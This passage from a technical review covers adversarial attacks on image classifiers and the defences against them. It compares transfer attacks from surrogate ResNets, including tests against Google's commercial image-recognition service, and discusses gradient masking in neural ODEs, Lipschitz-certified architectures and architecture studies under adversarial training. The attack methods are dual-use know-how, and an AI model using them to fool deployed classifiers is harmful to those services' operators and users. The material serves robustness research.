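DRA leads the benchmark, which raises the question of whether an attacker should train a better surrogate instead of editing the gradient. DRA fine-tunes all the weights of ResNet-50 so that it still classifies well but its gradient is closer to the gradient of the log-density of natural images. IAA has a similar aim but only tunes a few numbers, without retraining. It averages 48.1% against DRA's 86.4%, so changing all the weights appears to be far more effective.

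Retraining the surrogate does not always produce a stronger attack. The Meta-Transfer Attack, which trains a surrogate specifically for transfer, averaged only 47.0%. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 to agree with a second network gave 66.1%, about the same as BPA, which needs no training. Attacks that don't retrain the surrogate can also fool the adversarially trained target. OPS, which combines many image transformations with random noise, reached 60.9% against it and had the highest average in the benchmark, 91.2%.

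A simpler way to retrain is adversarial training with a very small perturbation budget. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon proposed attacking from such slightly robust surrogates in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). The 2026 benchmark does not include this method, but Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of it.

Their slightly robust ResNet-50 had an L2 budget of 0.1, which limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for such budgets, spreading the change evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image moves each value by only about 0.07 of a step on the 0–255 scale. The strongly robust version had an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives success rates in percent at two attack budgets, with the clean error in the first row.

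| Attack from ResNet-50 | VGG19, ε = 8/255 | ViT, ε = 8/255 | VGG19, ε = 16/255 | ViT, ε = 16/255 | Adversarially trained, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 0.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 22.2 |
| PGD | 50.7 | 12.7 | 72.7 | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| SGM | 68.1 | 17.4 | 83.0 | 31.8 | 22.7 |
| LinBP | 83.3 | 18.9 | 97.4 | 40.0 | 23.1 |
| IAA | 90.9 | 22.9 | 99.2 | 50.2 | 23.0 |
| Slightly robust surrogate | 86.8 | 41.6 | 96.7 | 63.1 | 24.8 |
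| Strongly robust surrogate | 19.4 | 17.6 | 68.7 | 73.3 | 62.0 |

Slight adversarial training helped most where gradient editing was weakest. It did about as well as LinBP against VGG19, but succeeded more than twice as often as LinBP against the vision transformer at the smaller budget. A common explanation is that adversarial training makes a network's output change more smoothly with its input and makes the network rely on features that other networks share.

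The strongly robust surrogate did poorly at 8/255, presumably because it had been trained to resist perturbations of that size. At 16/255 it was the only one of these surrogates to have much effect on the adversarially trained target, causing it to misclassify about half of the images it had classified correctly. Against VGG19, it was still less effective than ordinary PGD. The best level of robustness for a surrogate therefore depends on the target, which makes it harder to choose than γ, whose best value seemed to vary little between targets.

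Like the strongly robust surrogate, DRA often succeeds against an adversarially trained network and against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. DRA's success rate against DiffPure was 75.3% and the robust surrogate's was 69.4%, compared with about 15% for SGM in each test. Fine-tuning may therefore have made DRA's surrogate more robust as well as closer to the data distribution. Unlike the strongly robust surrogate, DRA's surrogate also transfers well to ordinary networks, with a success rate of 96.8% on VGG-16.

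A surrogate can classify poorly and still produce perturbations that transfer well. On images that the original ResNet-50 classified correctly, the slightly robust version was right 96.4% of the time and the version modified by IAA only 34.9%. Their perturbations fooled DenseNet-121 99.1% and 99.5% of the time, respectively.

Zhao and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed at 100% when they applied SGM's and LinBP's changes to the forward pass. This is hard to reconcile with Yan and colleagues' finding that halving ResNet-18's residual branches changed most of its predictions. Zhao and colleagues' changes may never have taken effect in the forward pass.

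Zhao and colleagues tested these attacks on Google's commercial image-recognition service, without knowing its architecture or training data. They submitted 100 images per attack and counted any change in the top label as a success. PGD changed 55 labels, SGM 60, the slightly robust surrogate 66, LinBP 68, the strongly robust surrogate 77 and IAA 79. With so few images, a gap of five could be due to chance, so SGM's advantage over PGD is uncertain. The service can also switch from one correct label to another, which would count as a success.

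## Changing the forward pass: no shortcut, smaller branches, bounded branches

Most of the attacks described so far keep the surrogate's predictions and change only its gradient. A designer can instead try to make the network harder to attack by changing the forward pass, which can mean removing the shortcuts, shrinking the branches or limiting how much each block can amplify a perturbation. Most tests of these changes use white-box attacks, in which gradient masking can make a network look more robust than it is.

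### Removing the shortcuts

Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, separated the effect of shortcuts from that of depth, which Wu and colleagues' comparison of surrogates could not do. However, they studied white-box targets, not surrogates. They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and paired each with a "chain" network that had no shortcuts but was otherwise the same, with the same number of parameters. A network of depth $n$ had three stages of $n$ units, with two convolutional layers per unit and either four or eight filters per layer in the first stage.

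The residual networks with four filters were consistently more robust than the chain networks, and they became more robust as they got deeper. With eight filters, the chain networks were more robust at depths 3 and 4 (18 and 24 convolutional layers).

Cazenavette and colleagues noticed that the residual networks in these two exceptions reached zero training loss very quickly. Their weights then stopped changing, so they missed the late part of training in which robustness normally improves most. But the training curves in the same paper fit this explanation badly. They show late improvement for networks that refine their activations over several iterations, while the robustness of an ordinary feed-forward network declined as training continued. (These curves come from a network of depth 1, so deeper ones may behave differently.)

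The networks were trained without adversarial examples and attacked only with FGSM. FGSM takes a single gradient step, which makes it a weak test, especially for deep networks, as Wu and colleagues' white-box results showed. The apparent benefit of depth may therefore come from the weakness of the attack.

This problem is less likely to affect the comparison between residual and chain networks of the same depth. Balduzzi and colleagues found that shortcuts make the gradient change more slowly between inputs, at least before training, which should make FGSM more effective against a residual network. A bigger concern is that the deeper chain networks were hard to train. A network that misclassifies many unaltered images will also have low accuracy under attack, even if the perturbation has little effect.

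Cazenavette and colleagues use sparse coding to explain the advantage of shortcuts. Sparse coding represents an input $x$ as a combination $Bw$ of a few columns of a matrix $B$, and a layer that computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(B^\top x - \lambda)$ roughly solves for $w$. If two columns of $B$ are nearly parallel, a small change in $x$ can shift the weight from one to the other. Mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two columns, measures this risk. It cannot always be small. For example, three directions in a plane have a coherence of at least 0.5, reached when they are 120 degrees apart.

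The paper arranges the weights of all the layers in one large matrix, where each shortcut fills in a block that would otherwise be zero. This lowers the smallest coherence that the architecture allows. The theory describes the best possible weights, but the weights that training finds may be much more coherent.

### Taking smaller steps

A designer can also keep the shortcut and multiply the branch by a number $h$:

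$$z_{i} = z_{i-1} + h\,f_i(z_{i-1}).$$

The factor $h$ is part of the network during both training and inference, whereas SGM's damping factor appears only in the attacker's backward pass. The formula is the same as a step of Euler's method for solving the differential equation $dz/dt = f(z,t)$, which follows the current slope for a time $h$. An ordinary ResNet has $h = 1$.

*Towards Robust ResNet* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect of step size with the equation $dx/dt = -2.3x$, starting from $x = 1$. The exact solution falls to 0.10 at time 1. With steps of size 0.1, each step multiplies the value by 0.77, which gives 0.07 after ten steps. With steps of size 1, each step multiplies it by −1.3, which gives −1.3, 1.69, −2.20 and so on. A small difference between two starting values is multiplied by the same factors, so it shrinks with the small steps and grows with the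 large ones. However, this example favours small steps because its exact solutions move closer together. If the equation were $dx/dt = 2.3x$, the difference would grow at any step size.

For a residual network with $L$ blocks, Zhang and colleagues prove that noise of size ε at the input grows to at most

$$\varepsilon + hLW,$$

where $W$ is the largest difference that the noise causes in the output of any branch. A 218-layer CIFAR network has 108 blocks, so choosing $h = 0.1$ reduces the second term from $108W$ to $10.8W$, provided that $W$ stays the same. Nothing in the proof guarantees that it does. A branch could learn to produce outputs ten times larger and cancel the effect of $h$. The bound also treats $W$ as fixed, although noise that has grown in the early blocks will usually cause larger differences in the later ones.

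By "robust" in the title, Zhang and colleagues mean that training remains stable and that a network trained on noisy data still classifies clean data well. The paper tests no adversarial attacks. On both measures, $h = 0.1$ was better than $h = 1$ for deep networks. Without batch normalisation, for instance, training a 110-layer network with $h = 1$ failed in two of five attempts. The best value was near 0.1 for networks of 110 and 218 layers, while a 20-layer network did well with anything from 0.1 to 2. With $h = 0.001$, the blocks changed their input so little that accuracy fell.

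Zhang and colleagues also found much smaller weights with $h = 0.1$. In one layer of the 218-layer network, their measure of weight size was about 4 in two runs, compared with 51 and 106 for $h = 1$. This is weak evidence about sensitivity to perturbations, because batch normalisation after a layer cancels any change in the overall scale of that layer's weights.

### Neural ordinary differential equations

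As the steps get smaller and more numerous, the network approaches a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). The neural ODE's output is the solution at a fixed time $T$, which a numerical solver computes from the learned function $f$.

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared networks containing a neural ODE with ordinary convolutional networks. The two kinds had the same first and last layers and nearly the same number of parameters. In the middle, one had a neural ODE and the other had convolutional layers with a skip connection, which made it a small residual network. Yan and colleagues solved the ODE up to time 1 with Euler steps of 0.1, so it was equivalent to ten residual blocks with $h = 0.1$, shared weights and an extra input for the time. The neural ODE network therefore applied its middle layers more often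 than the ordinary network did.

They trained each network three times on a mixture of clean images and images with random noise. The table gives average percentage accuracy under PGD on images that the network classified correctly before the attack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ImgNet10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary network | Neural ODE |
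|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 32.9 | 64.7 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 32.4 | 50.9 |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 14.0 | 27.2 |
| ImgNet10, 3/255 | 28.6 | 29.8 |
| ImgNet10, 5/255 | 11.2 | 12.3 |

The neural ODEs did much better on the two digit datasets. On ImgNet10 the differences were about one point, roughly the variation between repeated training runs. Penalizing how much the solution would still change after time $T$ improved these figures slightly, to 28.2% on SVHN and 14.5% on ImgNet10 at 5/255.

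Yan and colleagues attribute the robustness to a theorem that two solutions of the same differential equation never cross, but non-crossing doesn't explain why these networks would be robust. If the state is a single number, the solution for a perturbed input stays between the solutions that start on either side of it, but those solutions can move far apart. The solutions of $dz/dt = 5z$ never cross, yet the distance between any two of them grows 148-fold by time 1. With more than one dimension, a solution can go around its neighbours, so they don't confine it.

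### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed an ODE network that was meant to be stable and then investigated why it did so well. Each of its blocks has two states, $x$ and $z$, that drive each other through a matrix and its negative transpose. Leaving out the activation function and a small damping term, the equations are

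$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -W^\top z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = Wx.$$

The solution only rotates the combined vector $(x, z)$, so any difference between two inputs keeps its length. For the full equations, Huang and colleagues prove a form of stability that holds however long the solver runs. They built one network, SONet, entirely from these blocks, and another, SOBlock, by replacing only the first layer of a ten-layer ResNet with one. They trained both on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and, for comparison, trained the ResNet with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

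| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

Other attacks show that SOBlock has almost none of the robustness it appears to have under PGD. Its accuracy is 17 points higher than that of adversarial training after 20 steps of PGD, and 15 points higher on clean images. SOBlock misclassified every image under the CW (Carlini and Wagner) attack, which also follows gradients but replaces the cross-entropy with the difference between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival.

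SPSA uses no gradients from the network. It picks a random direction $v$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, compares the loss a short distance $s$ away on either side, and estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{\ell(x+sv)-\ell(x-sv)}{2s}\,v.$$

Averaging over many directions makes the estimate more accurate. For example, suppose the two-pixel classifier from the beginning, which computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$, first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Its output then changes only in steps, so its gradient at the image (0.7, 0.4) is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow, although (0.6, 0.5) is still an adversarial example. With $s = 0.1$, the direction (1, −1) gives SPSA the estimate (−2.26, 2.26), and the direction (1, 1) gives (0.45, 0.45). Their average is (−0.90, 1.35), which matches, to two decimal places, the loss gradient of the classifier without rounding.

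The rounding is a simple case of gradient masking. Three comparisons in the table point to the same problem in SONet and SOBlock. SONet lost 37 points when PGD took 1,000 steps instead of 20, while the adversarially trained network lost less than one. Changing the loss had a large effect on SOBlock and a small one on the adversarially trained network. SPSA has less information than PGD, so it should be the weaker attack. It was weaker on the adversarially trained network, but it did far more damage to SONet and SOBlock than PGD did.

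Huang and colleagues trace the masking to the solver. Fixed-step solvers take steps of a set size, while adaptive solvers estimate their error and adjust each step to keep it within a tolerance. Under 20 steps of PGD, SOBlock based on a wide residual network had a robust accuracy of 0% with either of two fixed-step solvers and 71.20% with an adaptive solver. A conventional neural ODE had 0% with fixed steps and 42.69% with adaptive ones. The adaptive steps shifted slightly as the attack changed the image, and the team argues that this disturbs the gradient.

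The evidence that adaptive solvers matter is good, but this explanation of how they matter is less convincing. Reducing the tolerance a hundredfold made the steps much steadier, yet SOBlock's robust accuracy fell only to 63.87%. CW also computes its gradients through the adaptive solver, so those gradients cannot be useless. The cross-entropy loss is probably part of the problem, because its gradient can become very small when the network is confident. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each solver, so the solver may also have influenced the weights. They could have ruled this out by taking a network trained with adaptive steps, computing the gradient with fixed steps and the same weights, and testing the resulting images on the original adaptive-step network.

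These findings do not directly explain Yan and colleagues' results, because Yan and colleagues used an Euler solver with fixed steps. But Huang and colleagues' fixed-step networks had 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so solving a differential equation does not by itself protect a classifier. Yan and colleagues' remaining advantage is limited to smaller images or budgets, and Huang and colleagues note that it falls far short of adversarial training. The 0% accuracy is also a reason to think that the advantage of Cazenavette and colleagues' residual networks under FGSM could disappear under a stronger attack.

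Later work has nevertheless continued to treat neural ODEs as naturally robust. Anumasa and Srijith (2021), in *Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Modelling in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, start from the premise that neural ODEs are more robust than ResNets, though not robust enough, and report that the choice of numerical method affects robustness. Gradient masking by the solver would also produce this result. Purohit (2023), in *Ortho-ODE*, reports better robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from limiting how quickly $f$ can change with its input. This approach has a firmer basis because it limits how far two solutions can separate.

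### How far a stack of blocks can stretch a perturbation

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A small constant limits the effect of every perturbation, including those that no attack has found. If a branch $f$ has the constant $c$, then for any two inputs $z$ and $z'$ of the block,

$$\|z+f(z)-z'-f(z')\| \le \|z-z'\| + \|f(z)-f(z')\| \le (1+c)\,\|z-z'\|.$$

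Each block multiplies the distance by at most $1+c$, so $L$ blocks multiply it by at most

$$(1+c)^L.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and 50 blocks, the bound is about 117, so small branches alone do not keep it low in a deep network. To keep it below 2, each branch would need a constant of at most about 0.014.

The step size $h$ enters this bound as $(1+hc)^L$, so dividing the same computation into finer steps gives no extra protection. Doubling the number of blocks and halving $h$ hardly changes the bound. With infinitely many steps up to time $T$, it becomes $e^{cT}$, the bound for neural ODEs that Yan and colleagues cite and Purohit builds on.

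The bound describes the worst case, in which every branch pushes two inputs apart in the same direction. Fifty blocks with $f(z) = 0.1z$ stretch distances 117-fold, while fifty with $f(z) = -0.1z$ shrink them to about half a percent of their original size, although $c$ is the same. Trained networks may be closer to the first case, since Li and Papyan found that the branches of a trained residual network tend to amplify the same directions.

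A bound on the whole network gives a guarantee for each image. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the function from the image to its class scores, with distances measured in the L2 norm. A perturbation of length $r$ changes the vector of scores by at most $Kr$. The difference between two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt2\,Kr$, which happens when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. If the network gives its chosen class $y$ the score $g_y$, no perturbation shorter than

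$$r = \frac{g_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y} g_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,K}$$

can change the answer. The numerator is the classification margin.

For example, suppose the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.2. With $K = 1$, the certified radius is 0.57 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. With $K = 117$, it is 0.005, about one step of a single colour value in an 8-bit image. The prediction may still be stable well beyond that distance, but the bound does not guarantee it.

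Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, that a certificate needs only one forward pass. Checking exactly whether any perturbation within a budget fools a general ReLU network is NP-complete, and so impractical for large networks. Certificates from randomised smoothing hold only with a chosen probability and require many evaluations of the network. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomised smoothing as the leading approaches to certification for L2 perturbations.

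The certificate does not depend on how the attacker found the perturbation, so it covers white-box attacks, transfer attacks such as SGM, and attacks not yet invented. Masked gradients cannot inflate it. But it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly and the certified radius is at least a stated value.

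### Blocks that cannot stretch

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of an ordinary network's layers gives a bound too large to be useful, so designers have looked for blocks whose constant is exactly 1. Adding more of these blocks does not increase the bound.

Meunier and colleagues proposed one in 2022, the convex potential layer (CPL). As Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, give it, the block computes

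$$z - \frac{2}{\|A\|^2}\,A^\top\sigma(Az),$$

where σ is the ReLU, $A$ is a learned matrix and $\|A\|$ is the most by which $A$ can stretch a vector. It is a residual block with two restrictions. The branch uses the same matrix in both of its layers, and it enters with a minus sign.

To see why the constant is 1, let $M$ again be the diagonal mask of active units. The block's Jacobian is

$$I - \frac{2}{\|A\|^2}\,A^\top M A.$$

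The matrix $A^\top MA$ is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and $\|A\|^2$. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian therefore lie between $1-2 = -1$ and $1-0 = 1$. Since the Jacobian is also symmetric, it cannot lengthen any vector. This is true at every input, so the block cannot increase the distance between any two inputs.

The branch is in effect a step downhill on a convex, bowl-shaped function, which gives the layer its name. Applying such a step to two points never moves them further apart if the step is short enough, and dividing by $\|A\|^2$ keeps it short enough.

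A block with two features and one hidden unit might have $A = (3,\ 4)$, so that $\|A\|^2 = 25$. For the input (1, 0), the hidden unit receives 3 and the branch is (0.72, 0.96). The block returns $(1-0.72,\ 0-0.96) = (0.28,\ -0.96)$, which still has length 1. If the block added the branch instead of subtracting it, it would return (1.72, 0.96), which has length 1.97, and it would triple the length of inputs in the direction of $A$.

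The general bound is far too loose here. The CPL branch alone can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, so $(1+c)^L$ would allow 50 blocks to stretch a distance by a factor of $3^{50}$, or about $7\times10^{23}$. The actual limit is a factor of 1, because the branch can only shorten or reverse components of the shortcut's output. How much a residual block can stretch distances therefore depends on how the branch combines with the shortcut, as well as on how large the branch is.

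Hu and Fredrikson developed LiResNet with other colleagues in 2023. They estimate each block's constant during training and add a penalty on the product of the constants to the loss, rather than fixing each constant at 1. They estimate the constants with power iteration, which repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. The blocks can then use whatever weights suit the task, as long as the product of their constants stays small.

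A block with a constant of at most 1 can still shrink distances, which weakens the certificate by bringing the classes closer together and reducing the margin. The ideal block preserves all distances. A linear layer with equally many inputs and outputs does this if its matrix is orthogonal, so that it only rotates or reflects its input. Hu and colleagues report that CPL and two similar designs become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

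Their own network, LipNeXt, starts with orthogonal matrices and updates them in a way that keeps them orthogonal. Hu and colleagues also prove that a convolution that acts on a single channel and wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only when its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels, for example, does not preserve distances, because it turns a pattern of alternating 1s and −1s into zeros. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some of its channels, which mix information between positions.

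LipNeXt keeps LiResNet's overall layout but removes the shortcut that adds each block's input to its output. Its blocks consist of orthogonal matrices, shifts and an activation that takes the absolute value of some channels. Each of these operations preserves the gradient's length, so orthogonality provides what He and colleagues wanted from the identity shortcut, a gradient that does not vanish with depth.

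### Certified accuracy and its cost

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results Hu and colleagues report, in percent. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three L2 radii. AOL is another design with a bounded constant, and BRONet is a 2025 network built from orthogonal convolutions.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL (2022) | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
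| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Since CPL, certified accuracy at the smallest radius has risen by almost nine points without extra data and by 17 points with additional training images from a diffusion model. The improvement at the largest radius is less clear. AOL, from 2022, still has the best result there without synthetic images, but its clean accuracy is ten points below that of the smaller LipNeXt. The larger LipNeXt also gains clean accuracy but loses certified accuracy at the two larger radii.

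The 110-layer ResNet of He and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 93.4% on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt comes within one percentage point of that, but only with 512 million parameters and synthetic data. Without the synthetic images, the guarantee lowers clean accuracy by at least eight points.

Clean accuracy falls much further on ImageNet. The best LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. The 34-layer ResNet that He and colleagues published in 2015 reached about 75% on clean images. LipNeXt has over twenty times as many parameters as BRONet, but its lead at 36/255 is only half a point when BRONet uses synthetic images and LipNeXt does not. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network with 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with LiResNet's earlier certified accuracy of 14.2%.

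More depth is unlikely to close the gap. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes with a radius of 1, increasing LipNeXt's depth from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers gave only 26.8%. Widening the layers helped more.

These radii are also small compared with the budgets in most of the attack experiments. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that moves each of them by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, four times the largest radius in the table. A certified radius of 108/255 guarantees that no L∞ perturbation of up to about 2/255 changes the answer. The 55.8% at this radius cannot be compared directly with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under PGD at 8/255. Their network was tested against much larger perturbations, but its accuracy is not guaranteed against a better attack.

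A correctly proved certificate may still be false for the network as it runs, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found certificates that rounding in the network made false, although the program that issued them had been formally verified and computed without rounding. An adversary who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's remedy is to include the rounding error in the bound. This error matters particularly in fast, low-precision formats, such as the 16-bit one in which Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt, because they round more coarsely.

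## Block design, depth and width under adversarial training

Certified networks are provably safe only against small perturbations. Adversarial training gives no such proof, but it lets a network keep useful accuracy against larger perturbations, typically up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Most work on adversarial training has improved the training method and kept the same architecture, usually a wide residual network (WRN). Several teams have since held the training method fixed and varied the architecture.

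### A study of 1,200 networks

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained more than 1,200 residual networks adversarially. Each network has three stages of blocks, and the second and third stages begin by halving the height and width of the representation. A name such as WRN-28-10 gives the number of layers (28) and the widening factor (10). WRN-28-10 has four blocks per stage, and WRN-70-16 has eleven.

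Their default training method was TRADES, which balances errors on clean images against errors on attacked ones. They trained for 100 epochs on examples from ten steps of PGD (seven for Tiny-ImageNet), with a budget of 8/255. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet. They tested the networks with FGSM, 20 steps of PGD and 40 steps of the CW attack, and ran AutoAttack on the final designs. All of these tests attack the network directly, so they measure its robustness, not its usefulness as a surrogate for attacking other networks.

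### Inside the block

Kaiming He and colleagues moved the activation to the start of the residual branch (pre-activation) so that nothing would block the shortcut. On clean images, this mattered mainly in very deep networks. Under adversarial training, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that pre-activation gave a substantial gain in networks of only 28 to 70 layers with the basic two-layer block, but made little difference with bottleneck blocks. The basic block did better in small networks and the bottleneck in large ones.

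They then split the convolution in the middle of the bottleneck. An aggregated convolution divides the channels into groups and processes them in parallel. A hierarchical convolution also divides the channels, but adds each group's output to the next group's input, so information can pass through one or several convolutions within a block. Finally, they added a modified form of squeeze-and-excitation (SE), which reweights the channels for each image.

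The table gives accuracies, in percent, as these changes are added one at a time to their largest network, which has eleven blocks per stage and a widening factor of 16.

| Block | Parameters | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | CW, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267 million | 85.51 | 56.78 | 54.52 | 29.76 |
| Bottleneck | 265 million | 85.47 | 57.49 | 55.07 | 32.08 |
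| + aggregated | 265 million | 85.47 | 57.50 | 55.53 | 31.63 |
| + hierarchical | 262 million | 86.29 | 59.48 | 56.94 | 33.46 |
| + modified SE | 270 million | 86.55 | 60.48 | 57.78 | 33.88 |

On CIFAR-10, the complete block raised robust accuracy under PGD by 3.7 points and clean accuracy by one point, with almost no change in model size. More than half of the robust gain came from the hierarchical convolutions. On CIFAR-100, the bottleneck contributed most, and aggregated convolutions slightly lowered accuracy under PGD. The complete block seems to be a safe improvement, but the value of each part depends on the dataset and the order in which the parts are added.

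The 3.7 points include no gain from pre-activation, because the basic block in the first row already uses it. Someone who started from a post-activation network would gain more.

None of this shows that the shortcut itself helps. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained a basic block without its shortcut, but they show the result only in a graph and draw no conclusion from it in the main text. They chose residual networks because Cazenavette and colleagues had found them more robust than chain networks of equal size, but that finding came from FGSM attacks on networks without adversarial training.

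### Squeeze-and-excitation

Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages through a small network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting weight between 0 and 1. It usually improves accuracy on clean images, but in the large bottleneck network it lowered robust accuracy from 57.49% to 56.87% under PGD and from 55.07% to 54.52% under CW.

Huang, Lu and colleagues suspected that SE suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly, so they gave it a shortcut of its own. The output then becomes

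$$u + su = (1+s)\,u,$$

which means that the module can at most double a channel and can never silence one. If two channels have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, ordinary SE makes one nine times as strong relative to the other. With the shortcut, the factors are 1.9 and 1.1, a ratio of only 1.7. This version raised accuracy to 57.86% under PGD and 55.95% under CW. The differences under PGD are small, since repeated runs of the network without SE varied by about 0.2 points.

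Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Principles* that ordinary SE helps, raising the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 30.59% to 32.64% under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. They attributed the disagreement to the reduction ratio $r$, which sets how much SE's small network narrows the list of channel averages. Huang, Lu and colleagues had tested ordinary SE only with $r = 16$.

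To check whether the reduction ratio $r$ explained the earlier result, Peng and colleagues added SE to a WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.38% without SE, 49.14% with $r=2$ and 47.44% with $r=64$, so the ratio matters. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because with $r=16$ SE added 0.40 points under PGD, where the earlier study had lost 0.62. The earlier network was about ten times larger and used bottleneck blocks and TRADES, while the WRN-22-10 used standard adversarial training. Any of these differences could have reversed the effect.

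### Smooth activations

Several studies have reported that adversarial training works better with smooth activation functions such as SiLU than with ReLU. Their smoother gradients may give the attack used during training better directions, as SiLU's derivative does in the Backward Propagation Attack, and so give the network harder examples to learn from.

Huang, Lu and colleagues found that whether smooth activation functions outperform ReLU depends on the training method. With their default method, ReLU did at least as well as the smooth functions in most cases. SiLU did better only with a longer method, which trains for 400 epochs and averages the weights during training. The smooth functions were also sensitive to weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and needed the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation to be exempt from it.

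On ImageNet, smooth activations had a clear advantage over ReLU even after short training. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, replacing ReLU with SiLU in a ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy from 30.59% to 34.07%, and replacing it with GELU raised it to 33.12%. Versions of SiLU with learnable parameters had looked better on some CIFAR-10 networks but did worse than plain SiLU on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues regard exempting batch-normalisation parameters from weight decay as the correct practice. If they are right, some of the earlier disagreement comes from an implementation detail.

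Removing two of the three activations in a bottleneck block lowered robust accuracy to between 22% and 28%, depending on which one remained. Linearity in the backward pass makes a surrogate's gradient more useful to an attacker, but in the forward pass it evidently reduces robustness, at least at this size.

### Shrinking the last stage

A different team, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), examined depth and width in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, published the year before the 1,200-network study. They started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks in each stage, and used standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to train 125 networks, covering every combination of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks per stage.

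The number of parameters predicted robustness poorly. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with more than 80 million, and networks with about 20 million differed by up to six points. The best one had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It had half as many parameters as WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th.

Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Reducing the last stage's widening factor from 10 to 4 also raised robust accuracy, to about the same level as the best depth setting, while using only 17 million parameters. However, removing the last stage entirely lowered robust accuracy by about two points. Combining the best depths with the best widths gave no further improvement.

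Huang, Wang and colleagues then scaled the narrowed network up and down. The last column of the table is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack.

| Widening factors by stage | Parameters | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Correct answers that survive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.1 million | 80.61 | 50.90 | 63.1 |
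| 5, 5, 2 | 4.3 million | 84.31 | 54.07 | 64.1 |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 million | 87.00 | 54.99 | 63.2 |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.3 million | 87.68 | 55.33 | 63.1 |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.1 million | 88.12 | 55.35 | 62.8 |

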